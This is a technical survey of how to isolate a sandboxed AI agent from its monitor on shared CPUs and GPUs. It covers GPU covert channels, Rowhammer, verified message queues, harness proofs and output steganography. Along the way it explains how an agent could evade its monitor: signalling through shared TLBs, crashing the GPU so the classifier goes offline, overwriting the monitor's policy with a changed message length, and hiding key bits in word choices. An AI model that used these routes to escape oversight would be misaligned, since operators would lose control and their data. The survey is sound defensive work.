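Core slicing and static multikernels give each partition its own cores, which removes only some of these leaks. The table compares this arrangement with one in which partitions take turns and only one runs on the machine at a time.

| Shared part | Partitions take turns | Partitions run at once on separate cores |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 caches, TLB, branch predictors | Flush and pad at each switch | Not shared |
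| Last-level cache | Divide by colour | Divide by colour |
| Kernel code and data | One copy for each partition | One copy for each partition |
| Buses and on-chip networks | No contention between partitions | Contention remains |

Dedicated cores work well against leaks through state held within a core, because no other agent uses that state. But the cores still share the path to main memory. When one core sends many requests to memory, another core's requests take longer, even if the two cores share no data and no cache space. Two agents could use that delay to signal to each other.

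To close this channel, the hardware would have to reserve a fixed share of the path for each partition, as Lau and colleagues' memory port does. Ge and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no mainstream processor could do this. Intel's limits on each core's memory bandwidth were approximate and left enough variation for a covert channel. For strict confinement, Ge and colleagues therefore allowed only one partition to run at a time across all cores.

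Under that rule, a monitor with little to do would leave most of the eight-core server's cores idle during its turn, and it could not observe the agent's machine while the agent was running. Because the monitor does not cooperate with the agent, an operator may decide to give it separate cores, divide the last-level cache and accept the remaining risk of a side channel through the memory path. Two agents that must not coordinate are a harder case, because both can cooperate to pass information. With present processors, it is safer to put them on different computers or never run them at the same time.

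The separate cores also have to be physical cores. Many processors present each physical core as two hardware threads, which share its caches and predictors while both are running. An operator has to turn this feature off or assign both threads to the same partition. An accelerator that both partitions use has its own caches and memory paths, and none of these measures divides them.

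## Why are shared accelerators hard to isolate?

An accelerator is almost a second computer inside the server. It has its own processors, memory, caches and page tables, and it runs the manufacturer's firmware. The kernel can decide which programs may use the accelerator, but it has little control over what happens inside. On the example server, this becomes a problem when the monitor also uses the accelerator, for instance to run a small AI model that classifies the agent's commands as safe or suspicious.

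### From the driver to the GPU and back

Suppose a program in the agent's virtual machine multiplies two matrices on a GPU. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, describe the main parts of this path on NVIDIA hardware. In outline, it works like this:

1. The program calls CUDA, NVIDIA's library for GPU computing. CUDA makes a system call to the GPU driver, which is part of the guest's kernel.
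2. The driver reserves GPU memory and fills in the GPU's page tables, which determine what each program on the GPU can reach.
3. The driver puts commands into a queue that the GPU reads. They tell the GPU to copy the matrices in, multiply them and copy the result out.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the matrices from main memory by DMA. The IOMMU translates each address and blocks any access outside the guest's memory.
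5. The GPU's processors do the multiplication. The GPU translates their addresses with its own page tables and keeps recent translations in its own TLBs.
6. The copy engine writes the result to main memory by DMA, and an interrupt tells the driver that the work is finished.

With direct access, the hypervisor sets up the IOMMU beforehand and has almost no part in these steps. This makes the GPU fast to use, but nothing outside the guest checks the commands.

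| Component that must work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| GPU driver | It gives one user access to another's GPU memory, or mishandles data that the GPU returns |
| GPU firmware | It sets up a partition wrongly or leaves old data behind |
| GPU memory and page tables | A stored translation changes, so a program reaches somebody else's data |
| IOMMU | The GPU reads or writes main memory that belongs to another guest |
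| Interrupt controller | A guest receives a false signal from a device |
| Links between GPUs | One guest's GPU reaches or observes another's |

If each guest has its own GPU and driver, guests don't have to trust each other's drivers as long as the IOMMU works. Without an IOMMU, a compromised driver could make its device read or overwrite any memory on the server. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* describes a small hypervisor that sets IOMMU permissions separately for each device and memory page. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off, so operators have to check that it is on.

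Some devices also do part of the IOMMU's job. With Address Translation Services, the GPU requests a translation once, stores it and then uses the real address directly. The host must therefore rely on the GPU to use only addresses that the IOMMU gave it, which a GPU with faulty firmware might fail to do.

Interrupts need separate protection because, even when a device belongs to a single guest, the hypervisor and all the guests share one interrupt controller. Bertschi, Sridhara and colleagues explain in *Devlore* how a malicious hypervisor could send a false interrupt to a confidential virtual machine and make its driver treat a device as ready too early. In their design for Arm, the hypervisor still manages interrupts, but trusted software checks each one against a record of what the devices sent. On a development board, this slowed typical applications for an integrated GPU by 0.06%. The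 design does not address side channels.

### Five ways to divide a GPU

Operators can give each guest a GPU or let several guests share one. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What users still share | Who can inspect the commands | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU for each guest | The host's memory and buses, and any links between GPUs | The guest | The GPU is idle when its guest has no work |
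| Time-slicing | The GPU's processors in turn, and its memory all the time | Whoever controls the shared driver | Waiting, and idle processors during small jobs |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The connection to the host, some address-translation hardware and sometimes the driver | The guest, or whoever controls the shared driver | Fixed partition sizes leave capacity unused |
| Trusted proxy | The GPU, although only the proxy operates it | The proxy | Delay and processor time for each request |
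| Confidential computing on the GPU | The same as for a whole GPU or MIG, depending on which it uses | The confidential virtual machine | Encrypted transfers, and no useful view for an outside monitor |

In time-slicing, users take turns on the GPU. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) explains that a GPU generally finishes one program before it starts the next. A job that needs a tenth of the processors can therefore occupy the whole device while it runs.

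MIG is an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU into instances, each with its own processors, memory and section of the level 2 cache. Instances run at the same time, so a small job doesn't block a large one. But they come in only a few sizes. An A100, a server GPU from 2020, has seven compute slices and allows instances of one, two, three, four or seven slices. If the monitor takes one slice, the agent's instance can have at most four, so the other two (29% of the GPU) stay idle unless another job can use them.

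*An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) reports that an operator can resize an instance only while it is idle. A GPU with four adjacent free slices may still be unable to host a four-slice instance, because the free slices don't begin where such an instance is allowed to start.

Confidential computing protects data on the GPU from the host. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt what they send each other, so the hypervisor can't read it. KNOX runs its models on an H100 in this way. The small overhead that Duddu and colleagues reported comes from checks and signed records, so it is little guide to the overhead of encrypting transfers. That overhead should matter less for a model whose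 weights stay in GPU memory, because the virtual machine sends them only once.

For a sandbox, the loss of visibility is the bigger drawback. A monitor outside the confidential virtual machine can't read the GPU traffic, and an agent that takes over the guest's kernel can tamper with a monitor inside the machine.

### Leaks between users of the same GPU

Each group of processors on a GPU has a small, fast local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs, so one user could read what another had left there, even from a different container. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time, which is essentially all of the card's local memory (84 processor groups with 64 KB each). A single query to a language model with 7 billion parameters leaked 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately.

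By February 2024, Qualcomm had released a patch for the leak on some devices and Apple had fixed its newer chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip was still vulnerable. AMD was still working on a fix. NVIDIA and Arm said that their GPUs were not affected. The leak is fairly easy to fix, since the GPU only has to erase a few megabytes between users.

Leaks between MIG instances are harder to close because they come from hardware that the instances share. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) suggested MIG as a defence against leaks, on the grounds that each instance had its own path through the whole memory system. Zhang, Allen and colleagues then found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) that all instances share the last level of the GPU's TLB. Two programs in different instances could use it to communicate at more than 25,000 bits per second, even while a neural network was training on the GPU. The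 team also built a countermeasure that blocked the channel.

Sharing this TLB also slows jobs down. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that a more efficient design raised performance by an average of 30.2% when several users ran jobs at once.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two more channels in 2026 on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. Counters on the GPU track how often it uses data in main memory, and the driver moves frequently used data into GPU memory. All MIG instances share these counters. On the GH200, containers are the only way to give MIG instances to different users, and the containers share one driver. One user's activity therefore affects when another's data moves.

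The formula for a noisy channel from the previous section turns the published rates into leakage times.

| Channel between MIG instances | Bits sent per second | Bits misread | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | 25,000 | 0.5% | 11 ms | 3.9 days |
| GH200 counters | 8,500 | 1.5% | 34 ms | 12 days |
| GH200 counters, faster version | 15,500 | 5% | 23 ms | 8.4 days |
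| GH200 shared driver | 8,100 | 4% | 42 ms | 15 days |

Even the slowest of these channels is about 60 times faster than the example channel that carried one bit in each 10-millisecond time slice. Two agents in separate MIG instances could use one of them to share a password almost instantly, or a model's weights within weeks.

The GH200 channels also leak information from users who aren't deliberately sending it. An observer could tell ten GPU workloads apart with 94% accuracy and estimate how many tokens (pieces of text) a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. If the monitor ran its classifier in a neighbouring instance, the agent might learn when the monitor checked something and roughly how much text it read.

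NVIDIA told the researchers that it acknowledged their findings but did not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse and said that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. Dismissing the leakage as coarse is reasonable for the side channel, which reveals the length of a prompt but not its words, but not for the covert channel, whose users choose exactly what to send.

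In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues present a side-channel attack on MIG's division of the level 2 cache, which was supposed to stop cache leaks. They point out that NVIDIA's documentation also describes MIG as a foundation of its confidential computing, so a weakness in MIG could affect both. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) recommends checking other components, including the command processor, for the same kind of sharing.

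Giving each guest a whole GPU avoids these channels inside the GPU, but GPUs in one server are often connected. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrates five attacks on two generations of NVLink, one of them between virtual machines. An operator can prevent this by giving both ends of every link to the same guest. The host's memory is harder to divide, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between GPUs through that memory.

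### When memory changes by itself

The failures so far let one user learn something about another, whereas Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips, lets a user change another's data. Repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A flipped bit may damage a model's weights. It may also change an entry in the GPU's page tables, which are stored in the same memory, and so give a program access to another user's data. A proof that the driver writes correct page tables doesn't prevent this, because the proof holds only if memory keeps what the driver wrote.

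*GPUHammer* (2025) produced only eight Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found far more flips.

| Study | Card | Flips per GB with error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
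| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. ECC stores extra bits with the data, which on these cards let it repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. If three bits flip, it may miss the error or change the data to another wrong value. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

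That was enough while flips were rare. In small samples of memory from the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 blocks with three. With ECC turned on, they still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. They also used the flips to gain administrator rights despite ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a complete takeover, measured without regard to ECC, now takes 1.1 minutes, down from 21.9 hours with the GPUHammer approach.

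NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA now advises operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU, watch for memory errors and use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. Lin and colleagues, however, assume in their threat model that the IOMMU is already on. An IOMMU keeps the GPU out of most of main memory, but it has to let the GPU write to the driver's own buffers, so it can't help if the driver mishandles corrupted data from one of them.

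The evidence is more reassuring for server GPUs. The A100 and H100 use HBM, a different kind of memory from that in the workstation cards, and The Next Web reports that neither NVIDIA nor the researchers saw bit flips in HBM. The Next Web still considers the A100 an open question, because its error correction is of the same class as the one that failed. The researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between users who don't trust each other.

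### The cost of checking every command

Most of these attacks require the agent to run its own programs on the GPU. A trusted proxy could prevent that by operating the GPU on the agent's behalf and refusing unexpected requests. Guillotine's hypervisor, which performs every GPU request for the model, is one such proxy. Guillotine also forbids SR-IOV, which makes one device appear as several that guests can use directly. The ban is meant to let the hypervisor monitor each interaction as it happens.

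Unlike direct access, this lets the monitor record the model's intermediate values, and change them or stop the computation partway if they match a pattern that researchers associate with harmful answers. The obvious objection is that this would be slow, but how slow is hard to judge because Guillotine is only a design.

The figures in LeftoverLocals allow a rough estimate of how many times a query uses the GPU. If each use exposed 5.5 MB and a query exposed 181 MB, the query used the GPU about 33 times. That is close to the number of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, so it may describe a single token better than a whole answer. Other software may issue several hundred smaller operations per token. The table assumes that an answer has 200 tokens and normally takes 4 seconds, and that a check delays the GPU by 10 microseconds. Only the figure of 33 comes from measurements.

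| What the proxy checks | Checks per answer | Added time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the finished answer | 2 | 0.02 ms | Under 0.001% |
| Each use of the GPU, at 33 per token | 6,600 | 66 ms | 1.7% |
| Each operation, at 300 per token | 60,000 | 600 ms | 15% |

So the delay from a quick check of every command would be acceptable for many agents. The proxy could reduce it further by checking the next command while the GPU works on the current one. But 10 microseconds is only long enough to compare a few addresses with a list. If a detector needed 1 millisecond to examine the model's intermediate values, 6,600 checks would add 6.6 seconds, and the answer would take more than two and a half times as long.

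It is also hard to say what a proxy should look for in GPU commands. The proxy can confirm that a matrix multiplication stays within the right memory, but it can't determine from the command whether the model is planning an attack or fixing a bug. Text is much easier to judge, and there is far less of it, so the proxy is usually better placed between the agent's tools and the model, where it handles prompts and answers. Perot and Chen's gVisor system, with its common model server, is already arranged this way.

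Under this arrangement, the agent can run any code in its own virtual machine, but only the model server's fixed software sends commands to the GPU. The model outputs only text, which can't issue GPU commands unless that software has an exploitable bug. Guillotine's stricter rule guards against such a bug.

Some agents need a GPU for their own code, for instance to train a model or test a graphics program. A proxy would have to accept arbitrary GPU programs from them, which removes most of its protection, so each of these agents needs a whole GPU to itself.

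### Proofs around a closed device

Several of the proofs described earlier do not cover accelerators. The seL4 theorem assumed that no device used DMA, SeKVM's proof trusts the IOMMU, and the Nitro engine's device management is not yet verified. BlueRock, which develops NOVA, publishes a formal specification and proofs for NOVA on a separate branch of the project. Anyone who wants to rely on them for DMA would have to confirm that they cover the IOMMU code, which is new on AMD machines.

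Verifying a GPU would be much harder, because a proof needs an accurate model of the hardware. Sorensen and Khlaaf contrast the volumes of documentation for ordinary processors with the few short tables NVIDIA provides for its GPU instructions. Nazaraliyev and colleagues had to work out the structure of the GH200's counters by experiment, so an earlier proof would have omitted the counters. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to examining NVIDIA's confidential computing.

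A GPU can produce a signed record of the firmware it is running, which lets a customer confirm that the firmware is the version NVIDIA released. Nobody outside the company can use that record to check whether the firmware erases memory between users or keeps MIG instances apart. Outsiders can test for such faults, as in the studies above, but can't show that none remain.

Verifiers can avoid much of this problem by treating the GPU as hostile. Let $D$ be the main memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU reach, and $M_a$ and $M_m$ the private memory of the agent and the monitor. If

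$$D \subseteq M_a \quad\text{and}\quad M_a \cap M_m = \varnothing,$$

then the GPU can't read or change the monitor's memory by DMA, whatever its firmware does. The proof needs a correct IOMMU and correct IOMMU tables, but no model of the GPU. It says nothing about timing.

The argument works only if only one side uses the GPU. When both sides use it, $D$ has to include some of the monitor's memory, and the separation depends on what happens inside the GPU, which nobody outside NVIDIA can verify.

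### One accelerator on the example server

In the example server's earlier layout, the IOMMU confines the accelerator to the agent's 46 GiB of memory. That layout meets the condition above, but it leaves the monitor without an accelerator for its classifier.

Suppose the operator now lets the agent and the monitor both use the accelerator directly. The IOMMU must then also let the accelerator access part of the monitor's 15 GiB of memory. If the IOMMU keeps only one set of permissions for the device, it can't distinguish the agent's requests from the monitor's. The boot program's check that the 11 memory regions don't overlap still succeeds, because it only covers what the cores can reach. Even if the kernels are fully verified and run on separate cores, a fault in the accelerator could copy the agent's data over the monitor's. Without a fault, each side could still learn about the other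 through the accelerator's shared hardware.

The agent could also interfere with the monitor by making the accelerator fail. On the NVIDIA generation that Lin and colleagues tested, an uncorrectable memory error stops every job on the GPU until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. If an error occurred after every hour of running and each reset took 20 minutes, the classifier would be unavailable a quarter of the time. The monitor therefore has to block the agent's risky actions whenever the classifier is down, or the agent could crash the GPU to take those actions unchecked.

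MIG would reduce the interference, but some hardware would stay shared. A safer way to share one accelerator is to put it in a third virtual machine with a model server. The agent and the monitor each exchange text with the server, so neither can run its own code on the accelerator. The IOMMU confines the accelerator to the server's memory. But the model server becomes part of the trusted computing base, because it reads the monitor's prompts and could falsify the classifier's verdicts. Either side can also estimate how busy the other is by timing the server's answers.

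Giving the monitor its own, smaller accelerator removes the need to trust a common server. The condition on DMA then holds for each accelerator separately, and the classifier keeps running if the agent's side crashes. However, the operator pays for a device that may be idle most of the time, and the two accelerators would still compete for the host's memory and buses.

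## How can isolated parts exchange data safely?

A sandbox with no openings would be the easiest to prove secure, but the agent inside it could not receive a task or return a result. Every useful sandbox therefore lets some data in and out, and an agent that cannot break the isolation can still try to misuse these permitted flows.

| Opening | How data crosses | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Both sides can access the same pages | The sender changes data while the receiver is using it |
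| Messages | The kernel or hypervisor copies data from one side to the other | The receiver mishandles a malformed message |
| Files | One side writes a file and the other opens it by name | The name leads to a different file from the one the receiver checked |
| Network services | A program on another computer acts on a request | The service can do things that the agent can't |

A proof of isolation can show that there are no other openings. The software at each end still has to cope with whatever arrives.

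### A length that changes after the check

Suppose the agent and the monitor run on different cores and share a page for messages. Each message starts with its length. The monitor checks that the length is at most 256 bytes, then copies the message into a 256-byte buffer in its private memory.

| Step | Monitor | Agent | Length in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Writes a 200-byte message | 200 |
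| 2 | Reads the length and accepts it | | 200 |
| 3 | | Changes the length | 4,000 |
| 4 | Reads the length again and copies that many bytes | | 4,000 |

The copy runs 3,744 bytes past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the monitor stores there, such as part of its policy. The kernel has worked correctly, because the monitor changed its own memory.

The simplest remedy is for the monitor to copy the length once, then check and use only that copy, as Sandlock's supervisor does with network addresses. The monitor must do the same with the text, or the agent could replace a harmless command with a dangerous one after the check.

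Even if the source code reads shared memory only once, a C compiler can turn that into two reads unless the code indicates that another program may change the memory. *SMT-based Deductive Verification of Device Drivers using the Pancake-to-Viper Transpiler* (Tyler, Legnani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language called Pancake, which has separate operations for shared memory. The compiler must not add, remove, merge or reorder these operations.

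Another remedy is to give each field only one writer. If only the monitor writes a field, the field always holds the value the monitor last wrote. Page tables can enforce this rule when each side's fields are on separate pages that the other side can only read. Otherwise, a hostile agent can break the rule. Fixed-size slots also help, because the receiver can find the next message without relying on a length supplied by the sender.

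### Queues with one writer at each end

LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices built on seL4, combines these ideas. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic et al., 2025) describes how LionsOS components communicate through queues with one producer and one consumer. Each queue is an array of $N$ slots. Only the producer writes the tail $t$, which counts the entries added, and only the consumer writes the head $h$, which counts the entries removed.

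1. The producer reads $h$ and checks that $t - h < N$, so there is a free slot.
2. It puts a reference to a data buffer in slot $t \bmod N$.
3. It increases $t$ by one.
4. The consumer reads $t$, sees that $h < t$, takes the reference from slot $h \bmod N$ and increases $h$ by one.

With $N = 8$, $t = 13$ and $h = 9$, the queue holds four entries in slots 1 to 4, and the next goes into slot 5. LionsOS requires $N$ to be a power of two, so the slot number is the last few bits of the counter. Even a nonsense counter value therefore points to a slot inside the array.

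The producer may have an old value of $h$, because the consumer could have removed more entries since the producer last looked. But $h$ only increases, so for any earlier value $h_{\text{old}} \le h$,

$$N - (t - h) \;\ge\; N - (t - h_{\text{old}}).$$

The free space is never less than the producer calculated, so the producer can safely add an entry without a lock. This also means verifiers don't have to consider every order in which the producer and consumer might run.

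Tyler and colleagues used this property to verify a network driver for LionsOS. In their model, reading $h$ can return any value between the last one the driver saw and $t$. They proved that the driver changes only its own end of each queue, never overfills a queue or reads from an empty one, and passes every buffer to the right place. In the process, they found a case where the driver could lose or overwrite a buffer. The verified driver performs within 20% of the unverified C version.

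The queues also need signals, because a consumer with no work goes to sleep. To avoid unnecessary signals, the consumer sets a flag when it needs to be woken. This can fail if the producer adds an entry after the consumer finds the queue empty but before it sets the flag. The producer sends no signal, and the consumer then sets the flag and sleeps with work waiting. If the producer later waits for a reply, both wait forever. The consumer can prevent this by checking the queue again after setting the flag.

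In *Using Model Checking to Develop and Verify sDDF Communication Protocols*, Darville (2024) looked for such deadlocks with Spin, a tool that explores every state of a simplified model. She found some and used Spin to develop better protocols. But people had to check by hand that the model matched the C code, and she left proving it to future work.

Weak memory ordering can also break a queue. Without the right barrier, a consumer may see the new tail before the slot's new contents and pick up an old reference. According to Trustworthy Systems' *News* (2026), an August release corrected the barriers in LionsOS's queue library for serial ports. The team checked the new version with GenMC, a tool for checking programs under weak memory ordering. According to *GenMC*, the tool verifies bounded uses of concurrent code, so the result is weaker than a proof that covers runs of any length.

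Other organisations have proved similar code correct. *Applying Formal Verification to Microkernel IPC at Meta* reports proofs of queue algorithms that also showed that two memory barriers were unnecessary. But programs can still misuse a correct queue. When the engineers removed a redundant check, they discovered that several device drivers had been using uninitialised memory.

### When the other side breaks the rules

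The LionsOS driver proof assumes that the component at the other end of each queue also follows the rules, for example that $h$ never passes $t$. But an agent that has taken over its machine can write any value.

LionsOS puts a small component called a virtualiser between the driver and its clients. An agent would therefore interact with the virtualiser, and verifiers would have to prove that it tolerates anything a client might write. Trustworthy Systems' *Verification of OS components via Pancake-to-Viper transpilation* lists the network driver as verified and work on other components as under way.

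The verifiers must also combine the separate proofs. Zhao (2025), in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, proposes the same kind of conditions that Colvin and colleagues used for seL4's lock. If component $i$ relies on condition $R_i$ and component $j$ guarantees $G_j$, the verifiers must show for every $i$ that

$$\bigwedge_{j \ne i} G_j \;\Rightarrow\; R_i.$$

Other components can rely on a hostile client only to stay within the limits that the page tables enforce. In *Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?*, Heiser (2025) lists composing proofs as a remaining challenge.

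The queues carry references to data that stays in shared memory, where the sender may still be able to change it. For incoming network data, LionsOS has a copier that gives each client its own copy, so clients can't see each other's packets. A monitor would need a similar copy of everything it checks.

Copying data and dividing a system into small parts need not make it slow. In a test on a small Arm board, LionsOS handled a full 1 Gb/s of network traffic with about a third of the processor to spare, while Linux levelled off at about 500 Mb/s. LionsOS was faster even though it switched between programs about ten times per packet, compared with two for Linux. The test was simple and the developers ran it themselves, so it doesn't show that LionsOS would beat Linux on a large server.

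### Airlock's channel

Airlock's supervisor and agent also communicate through queues in shared memory, but they must protect the channel from the host as well. Virtual machines normally exchange data through memory that the host can read and signals that the host delivers, so a hostile host could change a request in transit or send a false signal. Abdollahi and colleagues remove the host from both the data exchange and the signaling.

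1. Each confidential virtual machine gives the trusted firmware a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial contents.
2. The firmware checks that the policies agree and maps a shared region, 32 MB in the prototype, into these two machines only. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shared with the host.
3. To signal, a machine calls the firmware, which raises an interrupt in the other machine. The firmware reserves certain interrupt numbers for these signals and refuses any attempt by the host to use them.

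With current Arm interrupt controllers, the host can still see that a signal is on its way.

The team measured the channel on the development board that imitates the missing hardware.

| Test | Comparison | Airlock's channel |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two machines | 38.5 µs through the host | 9.9 µs |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 µs inside one machine | 30.9 µs |
| 256 KB message and reply | 171.8 µs inside one machine | 374.5 µs |
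| Bulk transfer | Two programs inside one machine | 51 to 70% lower throughput |

Short messages therefore travel slightly faster than they do between two programs in one machine, but large transfers are much slower. The lower throughput may partly explain why local tool calls took 39% longer in tasks that used the network heavily.

Keeping the host out still leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent. The agent's driver writes a header with the position and size of each queue, which the supervisor's machine uses to find the queues. An agent that controls its kernel can write false numbers or change them later, like the length in the earlier example. Airlock's security depends on the receiving code handling such numbers correctly, and nobody has proved that it does.

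### A proof about every action an agent can request

Even a flawless channel can carry a harmful request, such as one to delete the wrong file. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal proof to the harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions. The harness accepts only actions of a fixed type, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof shows that the harness enforces a policy whichever actions the model chooses.

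The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the AI as a procedure with no body. The procedure is specified only to return an action of the right type, so the proof must hold for every action of that type, however the model was trained and however capable it is.

In each step, the harness starts in state $s$, receives action $a$, produces an event $e$ and ends in state $s'$. An event represents an effect outside the harness, or no effect if the harness rejects the action. The policy $\Pi$ specifies which steps are acceptable. The theorem says that for every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ and every step $i$,

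$$\Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}).$$

The proof uses refinement, as seL4's does:

1. A simple model of the harness obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
2. The simple model and a more detailed one start in matching states.
3. Whenever the detailed model takes a step, the simple one can take a matching step with the same action.
4. If the simple model's step obeys the policy, so does the detailed model's.

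By induction, the detailed model obeys the policy for as long as it runs.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework whose interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read only files in its workspace, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Dafny compiled the verified code into Python. In tests with permitted and forbidden actions, the resulting program recorded only permitted events.

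AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, so a specification might merely describe what the code already does. To prevent this, the step that wrote the safety property had no access to the code. Each specification then had to be valid Dafny, and verification had to fail both when the pipeline removed the substance of the proof and when it inserted a plausible mistake.

The team tried two example agents, with and without hiding the code from the AI. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. But one specification was useless. It was for an agent that could read only documents on an approved list, and the template for the safety property had no field for documents. When the AI could see the code, it left the template's list of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be permitted was then true because no calls were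 recorded, and no rule covered the documents. The specification still passed all three checks. When the AI couldn't see the code, it treated each document as a tool call, so the rule applied to documents.

The file rule may have a gap as well. The published theorem requires each path to start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../secrets meets this requirement but leads outside the workspace, so other code has to resolve such paths first. Airlock's file service resolves every path inside the shared directory and doesn't follow links out of it.

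The guarantee holds only if every external effect goes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney do not verify the Python runtime, the sandbox, the kernel or the hardware, and they recommend using a sandbox underneath. They also trust Dafny's compiler and the code that converts the model's text into actions. Even if all of these components work, a broadly defined action weakens the guarantee. If the agent may run any shell command, the theorem shows only that each command it ran was a permitted action. The method therefore suits an agent that looks up orders and drafts replies much better than it suits a coding agent.

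Moon and Varshney call their guarantee universal and the guarantees of sandboxes empirical. That is fair for Docker or Firecracker, but seL4's theorems also cover every program an agent might run. Their harness proof has to assume that the agent can reach the outside only through the harness, and a verified kernel could ensure this.

### What a permitted service can reach

An agent that can use a service can reach whatever the service can reach on its behalf. Suppose a policy lets an agent contact only its company's code server, and the server automatically uses a machine with internet access to test any code it receives. The agent can upload a test that sends confidential data to an outside website, without making a forbidden connection itself.

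A proof about the kernel doesn't rule this out, because the connection to the code server is a permitted flow and the server is outside the proof's model. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise exclude misuse of authorised remote services from Airlock's guarantees.

A service can also accidentally expose the real credential to the agent by repeating a request's headers in its reply, because Airlock's supervisor puts the credential in those headers. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with public-key credentials, where the supervisor signs a request with a secret key that it never sends.

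Before permitting a service, an operator therefore has to find out what it can do and which other systems it can contact. The operator can limit the damage by using a separate account with few rights and by turning off features such as automatic tests. The operator can also place a small program that accepts only a few kinds of request in front of the service. Verifiers could prove that this program enforces its rules, but they would still have to trust the service to do only what each request implies.

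### Information hidden in permitted output

A filter can remove passwords from an agent's output, but the agent can still hide information in choices that look harmless. If it writes "big" for a 1 and "large" for a 0, a report with 20 such choices carries 20 hidden bits, and 13 reports are enough to leak a 256-bit key.

An output with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. If an operator allows $r$ outputs per second, the agent can send at most

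$$r \log_2 k$$

bits per second through their contents. The table assumes one output per minute and no other channel.

| Permitted output | Most bits per output | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 GB of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 4.3 hours | 15,000 years |
| A score from 1 to 100 | 6.6 | 39 minutes | 2,300 years |
| Ten items in any order | 21.8 | 12 minutes | 700 years |
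| 1,000 bytes of free text | 8,000 | 1 minute | 1.9 years |

As with timing channels, slowing the flow protects large secrets much better than it protects short ones such as keys. An operator can sometimes remove a choice without losing anything useful. For example, if the order of the ten items doesn't matter, the monitor can sort them.

The agent can also send information by choosing when to answer. If the receiver can tell which second of the minute a yes or no arrives in, there are 120 possible outputs instead of 2. Each answer then carries 6.9 bits, and the key leaks in 38 minutes instead of over four hours. To prevent this, the monitor can hold each answer until a fixed time and send a default if the agent hasn't produced one.

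The limit must apply to all outputs together, since an agent can split a secret between them. In LionsOS, the virtualiser for outgoing traffic can cap each client's bandwidth, so it could enforce part of this limit. The cap would count every byte sent, which gives only an upper bound on the hidden data those bytes carry.

For a coding agent, an output limit tight enough to protect a key would also block its work. A 20 KB code change contains 160,000 bits. The agent can't choose all of them freely because the code has to work, but it could still encode a 256-bit key in variable names and comments. It is safer to keep keys off the agent's machine, as Airlock does with credentials.

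## How much work does verification take?

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts the original proof of seL4's functional correctness at about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, the two trusted programs in core slicing would take 11 person-years to verify, Firecracker 115 and QEMU over 3,000. These are rough guesses, since effort doesn't grow in proportion to code, but they explain why people verify small kernels rather than whole cloud platforms. The rate is changing quickly. In 2026, two researchers working with AI agents verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days.

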